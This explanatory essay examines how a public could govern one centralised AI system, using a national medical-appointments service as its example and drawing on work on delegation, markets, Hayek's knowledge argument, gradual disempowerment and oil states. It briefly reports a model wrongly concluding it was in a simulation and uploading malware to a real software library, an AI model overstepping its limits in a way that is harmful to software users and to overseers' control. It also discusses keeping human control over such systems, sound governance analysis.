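# Collective governance of a centralised AI system that serves many stakeholders

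## What would it mean for one AI system to serve many people?

Collective governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means that many people decide together what an AI system does. This is especially hard when a whole public relies on a single, very capable system. Suppose a country runs one AI service to allocate all its medical appointments. The service reads referrals and health records, estimates how urgent each case is, and offers each patient a date, a doctor and a place. Patients, doctors, hospitals, carers and the taxpayers who fund the service all depend on it, but they do not all want the same thing from it. No complete mechanism yet exists for such a public to direct such a system. The evidence on how to build such a mechanism comes from theory, small experiments, company practice and older shared systems.

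### The system and the parties around it

A centralised AI system is a highly capable AI that somebody trains, runs and updates from one place, however many people use it. The appointments service could answer patients on forty million telephones and still be centralised. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and enough computing power can run it, but patients with the app on their telephones have neither.

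A controller is a person or body that can decide alone what the system does. In the example, this could be the health ministry or a company that runs the service for it. A principal is a party on whose behalf the system is meant to act. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the system affects, whether or not they use, own or pay for it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same broad sense and includes the public at large. One person can hold some of these roles and lack others. The ministry may declare that the service acts for patients, which makes every patient a principal, but no patient has any power to change the service. A daughter who loses a day's pay whenever her father has an appointment is a stakeholder, even if she has never opened the app.

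*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines alignment as the problem of making an AI system "behave well in accordance with the values of another entity". That entity may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Developers often set out the intended values in an AI constitution, a written statement of how a model should behave, and use it to train or judge the model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec.

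### One party or many, one system or many

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people hand a task they want done to an AI system. They sort cases by the number of human parties and the number of AI systems, always giving the number of human parties first.

| Case | Who delegates to what | In medical appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One party to one system | A clinic uses one system to run its own diary |
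| Single/multi | One party to several systems | A ministry runs separate systems for hospitals, family doctors and ambulances |
| Multi/single | Many parties to one system | Patients, doctors, regions and the ministry all rely on one national service |
| Multi/multi | Many parties to several systems | Each region runs its own system, and the systems compete for specialists' time |

One AI system serving many people is the multi/single case. The boundary of this case is less clear than the table suggests, because Critch and Krueger allow an institution to count as one party if it is united enough for an AI system to model it as a single person. They leave open when an institution meets that test. For example, a ministry that gives the AI system one clear set of instructions looks like a single party, although it represents millions of people with conflicting interests.

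In 2020 most technical research on catastrophic AI risk dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger doubted that this case would last. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders have a strong motive to seek a share in it. Its creators may also disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so didn't agree on its use in advance. This argument is based on incentives and has no experimental support, but the example illustrates it. A regional hospital group has much more reason to care who configures the national queue than who configures one clinic's diary.

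In 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed modelling humanity and its machines as one human facing one machine. Critch and Russell (2023) later judged this simplification insufficient in *TASRA*, because serious harm can also come from the misuse of systems that are "aligned" in the usual sense.

### Why obedience does not settle the matter

Suppose engineers have completely solved the single/single problem, so the appointments service does exactly what the ministry intends. The ministry asks for the shortest possible average wait. Brief consultations close to large hospitals bring the average down fastest, so people with complicated illnesses in remote districts wait longer. Telling the service to see the sickest first, or to see people in order of arrival, would have left other patients waiting. Each of the three instructions is defensible, and the service's perfect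 obedience gives no reason to prefer one of them. The service would be just as obedient to a ministry that wanted its critics at the back of the queue.

An AI system that reliably follows a given rule for combining people's preferences can still produce varying outcomes when the choice of rule is left to it. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated* (2026), researchers gave language models the preferences of a group and asked for a recommendation to the whole group. When the researchers named one of two rules for combining the preferences, every model picked the correct winner in every trial. When they left the choice of rule to the models, the results diverged. Claude and Qwen moved towards the outcomes that one of the rules would produce, while GPT moved away from them in one experiment and changed little in another. Outcomes also shifted when the researchers reran the same preferences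 or worded them differently. These findings are limited to particular models under particular conditions, and recommending an option to a group is far from running a national health service.

Greater intelligence would not obviously close the gap. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts mathematics, where intelligence can often replace detailed rules, with questions of value, where no single answer has everyone's agreement. If the system fills the gap with its own view of what people would want, that does not help the public either, because the decision then passes from the controller to the machine. The current Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency.

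Critch and Krueger suggest that a system's many stakeholders may find it easier to agree on what counts as misaligned than on what counts as aligned. Patients will argue about the order of the queue, but hardly anyone wants the appointments service to lose the country's medical records or collapse during an epidemic. For the most powerful systems, Critch and Krueger therefore set the minimum standard at human survival. Minimum standards of this kind leave open whose priorities should count in most of the service's day-to-day decisions.

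### Benefit, input, control and agency

Calls for AI that serves everyone can refer to four different things, and a service can provide any one of them without the others.

Sharing the benefits means that people gain from what the system does. The ministry might set every priority in private, forbid clinics to book outside the service, and still halve the waiting time in every district. Patients would be better off but would have no say, so they could not stop the ministry if it later decided to favour some districts.

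Public input means collecting people's opinions, which the controller is free to ignore. The ministry could survey a million patients each year and publish every answer, but if it left the queue as it was, waits would be no shorter and clinics would be no freer to make their own arrangements. Input can improve decisions, particularly where officials do not know what patients are going through, but it has influence only while the controller is willing to listen.

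Collective control consists of decisions by many parties that bind whoever operates the system. Critch and Krueger usefully distinguish instruction, which tells a system what to do, from control, which lets people keep or regain command when instruction fails. Unplugging the system is control, because it overrides any typed instruction. By this test, a patients' assembly that votes on priorities has control if its vote binds the ministry, but has only provided input if the ministry alone can override the settings. Even with control, the assembly may choose badly and lengthen the wait for everyone, or decide without consulting the public and impose one queue on every village clinic.

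It also matters how much of the system's development that control covers. Bachmann and colleagues distinguish collective control from alignment and trace it through the whole development process, beginning with the decision whether to use AI at all. Developers then choose the data, labels, model design and training objectives. In the example, somebody has to decide whether to train the service to judge urgency from old records, even though people who rarely saw a doctor have few records, and how much speed to give up for fairness. If an assembly votes only on the finished service, all these choices have already been made.

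Distributed agency is the ability of individuals and communities to make and carry out their own decisions without the centre's permission. A district has it if it can keep its own nurses, hold back some appointments and run a telephone line for people who prefer to speak to a person, even if it has no vote on the national service, never receives a survey and gains little from the central queue. Agency requires practical means as well as legal permission, since a right to book elsewhere is of little use once every doctor's diary exists only inside the national system.

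### Who decides today

As of late 2026, the companies that develop the leading models decide how those models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI says that anyone at the company may propose amendments and that staff from across the company approve the final version. It also takes public input, in the sense given above, by inviting comments, and reports that many changes have come from them. The hierarchy ranks only those who give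 instructions, so a patient who never uses the model has no rank in it and must rely on the Spec's general rules on harm and care.

Anthropic, a rival developer, published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. The company describes it in *Claude's Constitution* as the "final authority" on its vision for the model. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic itself acknowledges that this is not a constitution "flowing from the governed". Microsoft published its own code of conduct in September.

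Some company rules would directly affect the appointments service. Under a policy in force since 12 November 2026, Anthropic requires qualified human oversight and disclosure to the people concerned for decisions that affect health, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Such a rule would protect patients, but they would have no power to stop the company from dropping it.

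The assumption of perfect obedience also overstates how reliably present systems follow instructions. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. The Harvard Gazette describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library. The public would therefore need protection from a system that disregards its instructions, as well as from instructions given without regard for the public's interests.

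### Why centralise at all?

Cost and security are both reasons for centralisation. Few organisations can afford the computing facilities needed to train a leading model, which favours a small number of developers. One guarded site also gives thieves fewer ways to steal a model's weights than a hundred sites would, and nobody can reliably recall the weights once they have been copied.

The strongest argument for centralising a dangerous AI system is that it reduces the risk of misuse, and those who make it often point to nuclear weapons, which governments keep in very few hands. If each of a hundred independent holders had, say, a one per cent chance of misusing the system, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With a single holder, it is one per cent. This calculation assumes that the single holder is no more likely to misuse the system than the average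 of the hundred. It also ignores the scale of the damage, which may be greater with a single holder because nobody of comparable strength can resist it, whereas among a hundred holders the others may be able to resist the one who misuses the system.

Critch and Krueger add a reason for centralisation that applies only if control is shared. Developers who cannot share control of one system have a motive to race to build their own, and may cut corners on safety to finish first. Joint oversight would weaken that motive. It could also restrain risk-taking. Each group may accept dangers for the sake of its own aims, but a public disaster would hurt them all, so when two groups take part, both have a reason to argue for public safety. They treat these benefits as possible, not assured, because shared oversight can also lead to collusion, groupthink and confusion over who is responsible.

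Whoever controls the central system can use it against everyone else, and this danger grows as people come to depend on the system. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and end up protecting the trees as their only source of food. For example, after ten years of a national appointments service, clinics may no longer have the staff or records to run a queue themselves. The controller would then know that switching the service off would harm the patients the off switch was meant to protect.

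The problem assumes a centralised system, but that outcome is not certain. Several companies offer competing models today, so the present world is closer to the multi/multi case. The incentives that Critch and Krueger describe also work against a lasting monopoly, because creators can profit by selling copies and rivals will try to reproduce successful systems. Cost, security rules or a decision by governments could still lead to centralisation.

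People disagree about how much to prepare for that possibility. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view that people will manage to coordinate once powerful systems exist. Its supporters can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned ozone-damaging chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. On the pessimistic view, technology can move too fast for the people who are supposed to manage it, as in the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause prices to collapse suddenly. Neither precedent involved a single system under one controller. If the controller of such a system could refuse to share power once it was running, a response that took 14 years would come too late.

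## Why would markets not keep the system answerable?

Customers can influence a company without a vote or a seat on its board by taking their business elsewhere. If a café burns its coffee, its customers go next door, and the owner has to improve or close. This works only if customers have other suppliers to turn to, can afford to switch, and have money that the supplier does not want to lose. They have more influence if they also know things about their own work that the supplier needs and cannot learn without them. If customers could discipline the operator of a centralised AI system in this way, nobody would need new institutions to control it.

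### What gives buyers power over a supplier

A single national appointments service has no rivals by definition, though it may appear to have some. Ten companies could sell booking apps, but if all of them send their requests to the same underlying model, a patient who switches apps gets mostly the same service. Economists point out that even a monopolist may behave well if a newcomer could enter the market and take its customers. But entering this market takes a great deal of computing power, and a government that had centralised the system for security would probably forbid new entrants.

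Where rivals do exist, the cost of switching limits the pressure they exert. If moving a clinic's records and retraining its staff would cost £50,000, and a rival service is otherwise equal, the operator can worsen its terms by up to £50,000 before the clinic gains by leaving. A right to move data between providers would lower that cost, but it would not bring back staff who remember how to run a queue. Using the system can also raise the cost of switching, because a clinic that has spent years correcting the service would have to start again with a rival. Inc. Russia reports a similar argument from Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. He says businesses that use closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, give up knowledge as well as money, through their queries, feedback and corrections.

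Buyers also have influence in proportion to what they spend. If a hundred patients each spend £100 on care, a supplier that loses ten of them loses a tenth of its income. If one patient spends £9,010 and the other ninety-nine spend £10 each, the total is the same, but losing ten of the poorer patients costs the supplier only one per cent of its income. Most people's spending depends on their wages, so their influence as customers would shrink if AI systems took over most paid work. In the national service, the ministry pays the operator and patients do not, so only the ministry could reduce the operator's income by leaving. The daughter who loses pay over her father's appointments is not a customer, so a market gives her no influence.

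### Hayek's argument that a centre cannot know enough

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) made the classic case that no centre can do without local people. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that the board could never have that information, because it exists only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in the minds of millions of people.

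He accepted that well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. His argument concerned "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle this week or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot give the centre this knowledge, because statisticians produce them by lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. In the appointments service, a village receptionist may know that the bus does not run in snow, and that a certain patient always says she is fine when she is not.

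People making local decisions still need some information about the wider world, and Hayek argued that prices give them enough. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without anyone ordering them to. Only a handful of people need to know why the price rose.

Hayek described competition as planning by many separate people, and monopoly as midway between competition and central planning. If he was right, the operator of a single system would be at a permanent disadvantage, and people with local knowledge could bargain with it.

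People have long hoped that computers would prove Hayek wrong. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* recounts how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, to allocate resources without market prices. They balked at the cost and never built it. Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Faster computers alone do not answer Hayek's argument, because they can process only information that somebody has already collected. AI poses a new challenge because it may also be able to collect local knowledge.

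### Two managers and a headquarters

The most developed version of this challenge is a mathematical model by the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. The model has two local managers and a headquarters. In one example, the managers run two cafés and the headquarters runs the chain. The parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they earn money together and divide it.

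Ownership matters because it determines what each party would have if they failed to agree on the division. A manager who owns her café can carry on without the chain instead of leaving with nothing. An owner therefore gains more from learning local tastes, because that knowledge raises what she could earn alone and so improves her bargaining position.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the money by the Shapley value, a standard formula for sharing joint earnings. Each party's share is the average of what its arrival adds across the six possible orders in which the three parties could enter a room. In three of these orders a manager enters before the headquarters, and she adds only what she can earn alone because the model does not allow the two managers to team up without the headquarters. In one order she enters after the headquarters but before the other manager, and in two she enters last.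 These three situations therefore count for a half, a sixth and a third of the average.

Two numbers then determine her incentive to make an effort. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the fraction of the return on her effort, from 0 to 1, that she could realise without the headquarters. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which that return grows when the headquarters directs both cafés together. A λ of 1 means coordination adds nothing.

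Suppose that some extra effort by the manager would add £60 to what she and the headquarters can earn from her café. If she owns the café, she receives a sixth of the £60, which is £10, plus half of what she could realise alone, which is £30 × α. If the headquarters owns both cafés, she receives a sixth of £60 × λ, which is £10 × λ, and nothing for what she could do alone. The part of her share that comes from entering last is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when 10λ is greater than 10 + 30α, or

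λ > 1 + 3α.

| α: what the manager can realise alone | Her gain if she owns the café | λ above which central ownership is sure to produce more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | £16 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | £25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | £40 | 4 |

The headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so whenever λ exceeds the threshold, all three parties try harder under central ownership and produce more in total. Central ownership can produce more even when λ is below the threshold if the headquarters' investment matters much more than the managers'.

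### How AI could shift the balance

This calculation assumes that the headquarters can run any café it owns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next suppose that each café is useless without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. A headquarters that owns both buildings but works with only the first manager then gains nothing from the second building. Central ownership therefore no longer strengthens the headquarters' incentive, but it still weakens the managers'. Local ownership always produces more in this case, which is Hayek's conclusion in mathematical form.

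AI could undermine that conclusion by making local knowledge transferable. It can digitise old records, use transcripts and sensor data to learn skills that workers practise but cannot explain, and find patterns that no person could list. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of the American retailer Walmart, whose head office can use sales data to find the kind of local demand that once only a shopkeeper would have noticed. If the headquarters can take over the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

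AI could also increase how much a headquarters can process. In a larger version of the model there are N managers, and the headquarters can process the affairs of only K of them. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred clinics and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if the central office can handle ten clinics, which would be an extraordinary gain from coordination. The threshold falls to about 2.4 if the office can handle fifty, and to about 1.2 if it can handle all of them.

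Under central ownership the chain may earn more, but its managers can no longer leave with a working café, while a headquarters that holds the buildings and the knowledge can earn something without them. The managers' loss of that alternative affects who answers to whom as much as the total they produce does. Central ownership can therefore make a system both more efficient and harder to hold to account.

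### What the model leaves out, and its early evidence

The model counts only what the parties produce together. It leaves out customers, so it cannot show whether patients would get shorter waits or be made worse off by the ministry's savings. It also has no rival headquarters. The parties choose the owner by agreement, whereas a real controller might take control without their agreement. The model ignores the risk of the headquarters abusing its position, and it applies the same coordination multiplier to every combination of cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use λ and α to make the logic precise, but do not measure either in a real organisation.

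Information technology and centralisation have often advanced together. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers began deciding what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the sector's sales in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today. Across the American private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger.

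Brynjolfsson and Hitzig judge this evidence "largely consistent" with their predictions, but caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. Their caution is justified, because almost all of the evidence concerns older technology, and concentration can rise for other reasons, such as private-equity investors buying up small firms. Their only example of a language model making every key decision for a business is Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in 2025. The shop made no profit, but that is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

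Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) also discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. People still handle rare cases better than machines that have seen few examples of them. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars must act on its own. Laws may require a human doctor or judge, and people may prefer one anyway. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson responded briefly to these objections when they presented *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* at a workshop on transformative AI. They accepted that some knowledge is hard to capture, but answered that this objection "fights the premise of the workshop", which assumed an AI that can match human thought. They conceded that physics requires some decentralisation, but replied that the economy could still be far more centralised than it is today. They treated legal limits as a matter of politics and law more than economics. Their conclusion depends heavily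 on how capable AI becomes and on whether governments choose to resist centralisation. The workshop slides list Hitzig as affiliated with both Harvard and OpenAI, a company that might run such a system.

### Could AI strengthen local people instead?

The economist Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, that knowledge can also flow outwards. A café chain keeps much of its knowledge about marketing and supply at its headquarters, while its franchisees follow a manual. An owner with a capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock without the chain. Goldfarb adds that AI lets one person do work that used to take a department, and that it may spread as quickly as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI.

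In the model's terms, Goldfarb argues that AI raises α. If AI helps the café manager realise half of her return on her own instead of a fifth, the threshold for λ rises from 1.6 to 2.5. AI may also raise λ by making central coordination more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards but expect coordination to favour the centre where local units depend heavily on one another. Theory alone cannot show whether α or λ will grow faster.

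The manager's α also depends on who supplies her AI. If she rents it from the company she is bargaining with, that company can withdraw it during a dispute, lowering her α when she needs it most. Goldfarb points to online platforms such as Shopify, which give small sellers sophisticated tools and leave business decisions to them. But the sellers have this independence only as long as the platform keeps them as customers. Goldfarb recognises this problem and expects developers to have limited power over others "if there continues to be several competing models", a condition that a single centralised system would not meet.

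The economist Acemoglu (2023) doubts that markets would prevent centralisation. He thinks AI may lead them to centralise information, since control of data keeps newcomers out and a large part of humanity may end up relying on one model. He therefore wants regulation to protect decentralisation, although Hayek's essay is usually read as a case for leaving that to markets. Acemoglu also doubts that AI could make central planning work. He takes Hayek's remark that dispersed knowledge cannot enter into statistics to mean that no language model could fully capture it. Even a planner with all the necessary data would be dangerous, he argues, because the power might serve bad ends. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and he used it to extract as much grain as possible while five million people died in the famine.

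### Knowledge that nobody can collect

Critics of central planning also argue that some local knowledge would stay out of reach however capable the collector became. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan, but who could not list the cues she is responding to. An AI trained on recordings of such meetings would learn from what somebody chose to record, and that choice depends on human judgement about what matters.

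Self-driving cars have already weakened the argument from unspoken skill, because Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that instruction cannot replace. The Cosmos Institute replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, whereas a bank manager interprets intentions and stands to lose her own reputation. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay objected that claims about what AI will never do well have fared badly over the past decade. The argument therefore offers uncertain protection, because AI may come to acquire the skills it relies on.

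The argument about new knowledge is stronger, because some facts do not exist until somebody acts. In 1979 Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Its success created a demand that no earlier survey could have measured. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* similarly distinguishes discovering knowledge in context from computing with data that somebody already has. In the appointments service, a district nurse might try evening clinics in a supermarket and discover that they reach men who never see a doctor, a fact that no archive contained before.

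Even so, the operator of a dominant system can let others make such discoveries and then copy them. If the nurse books her supermarket clinics through the national service, its operator learns of her success as soon as she does and can repeat it everywhere. That may be good for patients, but it leaves her no bargaining power. The same reader agreed that the essay explains why nobody will plan an entire economy, but pointed out that society could still become far more centralised. An operator that controlled just one indispensable system would not have to answer to its customers.

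### Competition among AI developers today

Buyers can currently choose among several AI developers. In 2023, Acemoglu described a field led by Google and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell leading closed models, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China offer models with open weights, which anyone may download, run and adapt. Newcomers are still joining them, such as Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, which released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026.

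The company's case for such models borrows from Hayek. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* argues that gathering local knowledge for a central intelligence would fail for the same reasons as central planning. The company earns its money by helping customers adapt models to their own work, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Open models can be very cheap. DeepSeek V4 can cost a hundredth as much per million tokens (word fragments) as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nova empresa da 'mãe do ChatGPT' lança primeiro modelo de IA; conheça*. Price per token doesn't measure how well a model does a job, but a gap this large gives buyers with simple needs a reason to leave an expensive supplier. Bridgewater, a large investment firm, worked with Thinking Machines to train one of Alibaba's open models on its own financial data. Inc.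 Russia reports that the resulting model scored 84.7 per cent on financial reasoning tasks, beat the closed models in the comparison and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Staff of the two companies ran the test, and nobody has checked it independently. If the result holds up, a firm with valuable data can do some of its work without the best general model.

However, the newcomers are not fully independent. Thinking Machines admits that Inkling trails the strongest models, both open and closed. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training, and trained Inkling on Nvidia's chips. If other developers stopped releasing their weights, or the chip supplier favoured one customer, a similar start-up would find it harder to enter the market. Thinking Machines also has not explained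 how it will pay for its computing facilities. To run Inkling itself, a clinic would need hardware able to handle the model's 975 billion parameters (its weights), so it would probably rent the model from somebody else.

The gap between open models and the best closed ones matters more for some tasks than for others. A model that is a year out of date may book medical appointments perfectly well but be useless against attackers who have the newest one. Market share can also be a misleading measure of how much pressure a developer is under to treat its customers well. A developer with 30 per cent of sales may face little pressure if its customers cannot move their work elsewhere, while one with 90 per cent may have to treat them well if they could quickly switch to a free model.

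Buyers can put pressure on AI developers now, while comparable models are on sale, but that pressure might not last if one developer drew far ahead, kept its best system for its own use, or received a monopoly from a government. Open weights offer some lasting protection, because people could keep using the copies they have already downloaded. Clinics could at least fall back on an old model, if they were still able to run a queue themselves.

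Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in support of open-weight models, argues from the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is weaker for the most dangerous systems. Goldfarb warns that wide access to AI also gives more people the means to mount cyberattacks and develop advanced weapons. A government that centralised AI to prevent such misuse would have to restrict the rivals and open models that customers could otherwise switch to, so it could not rely on competition to keep the operator answerable.

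## Why would elections and regulators not be enough?

People who cannot switch to another provider can still vote. Governments have broken up monopolies, capped water prices and closed unsafe factories. Patients who dislike the national appointments service could elect a party that promises to change it. Parliament could also set up an inspectorate to monitor the queue every day, since voters lack the time and records to do so.

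Even without AI, elections reveal little about what voters think of specific issues. One vote every five years covers everything from taxes to war, so nobody can tell from the result what the public thinks of the queue. An operator that updates its model every month would make sixty changes between two elections. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites a survey in which more than 80 per cent of Americans said that elected officials do not care what people like them think. A deeper worry is that AI could take away part of what gives votes their force.

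### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people for two reasons. The explicit reason is that people vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. The implicit reason is that economies and states cannot run without human workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have to keep those people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. The paper suggests that the implicit reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

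Two figures support the economic half of the argument. About 60 per cent of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States pays for labour, a share that has changed little for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. The first figure measures income and the second measures spending, so they cannot be added together. They describe an economy in which people mostly make things for other people, and would lose most of their influence as customers if they lost their wages.

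People could lose this influence while growing richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, and labour's share falls to 10 per cent. Workers now receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before, but they direct a tenth of the economy instead of three-fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In that case, workers would prosper shortly before they lost their bargaining power, and would have little reason to protest in time.

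Household spending need not fall as fast as wages. Households also live on pensions, benefits and investments, and a government could tax AI profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but point out that a government that provides most people's income would no longer depend on them for taxes, while they would depend on it for everything they buy.

### Taxpayers, officials and soldiers

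States have historically needed their citizens' money, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed rulers towards more responsive institutions. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law. Both became democracies about two generations later. A government that collected most of its revenue from a few AI operators would lose less by neglecting schools or ignoring its citizens.

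A government relies on officials to carry out its orders, which limits what it can do. Suppose a minister wants the ministry's critics moved to the back of the queue for medical care. In a service run by people, thousands of receptionists and managers would have to take part, and some would refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In a centralised AI system, one person with the right access could do it by changing a setting. A model might refuse the instruction, but whoever controls its training can train it to comply.

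A government that relies on human soldiers and police cannot badly mistreat the population from which it recruits them, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both constraints and could help a government stop protests before they grew. The legal system would protect people less if AI systems drafted and interpreted laws that citizens could no longer understand without an AI system of their own.

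This could happen without a plot by machines or ministers. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because AI is cheaper and faster than officials, and because a country that held back could fall behind its rivals. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass and to draft those laws. The paper supports its theory with historical cases, but does not measure how much of a government's responsiveness comes from votes and how much from its need for its citizens.

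Some groups do not fit the theory neatly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates depend on migrant workers for most of their labour, yet these workers have almost no political influence, partly because the authorities can send them home. Being needed gives people influence only if they can safely withhold what others need. Pensioners supply little labour and no recruits, yet politicians in many democracies take great care not to offend them, because they vote. Votes can therefore protect people who have little to withhold, but pensioners vote in countries whose workers, officials and soldiers also want elections to continue. We do not know whether voting rights would survive if the state needed almost none of its voters, because no country has yet been in that position.

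### What oil states can teach

States that depend on oil revenue come closest to such a test. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live more on rent from a resource than on taxes from their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments grow more independent of citizens they do not need to tax. Such a government can also spend its revenue on keeping the army and the wealthy loyal.

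Researchers have argued for decades about whether oil weakens democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He proposed three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for representation, oil money pays for repression, and an economy built on oil does not draw people into the skilled jobs that help them to organise. These correspond closely to the state's dependence on taxpayers, soldiers and workers described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

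Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries like Saudi Arabia and Denmark. Many oil producers had autocratic governments before anyone drilled a well. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods to see whether each became less democratic as its oil income grew. They found no general tendency, and some signs of the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the whole period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth did make a transition to democracy less likely after governments took over their oil industries.

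The evidence that oil helps autocracies survive is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil's political effect depends on who receives the money. This also matters for AI, because profits from a centralised system could go to a company, to the state or directly to citizens.

Norway is the best-known case of a democracy that survived oil wealth. It had had parliamentary government since 1884 and universal suffrage since 1913 when it found its first large oil field in 1969. The state puts its oil income into a fund and limits what governments may spend from it to roughly the fund's expected return, currently about 3 per cent of its value a year. Taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most public spending. Norway's experience suggests that a country can receive a vast income without losing democracy if strong institutions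 are already in place and the government keeps taxing its people.

The comparison with oil states understates the problem in one respect. Oil replaced some of Norway's tax revenue, but the state still needed Norwegians for almost everything else, including teaching, staffing ministries and guarding the border. AI might replace both the revenue and the work within a few decades. The comparison may also overstate the problem, because oil states sell mostly to foreigners, whereas an AI operator that earns its money from customers at home would suffer if they became poor. That protection would shrink if businesses run by AI bought most of the operator's services, as *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests they might. Citizens can also lack influence without being poor, as in the Gulf monarchies, where they enjoy high living standards but have little power to change their rulers.

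### What a parliament needs from a regulator

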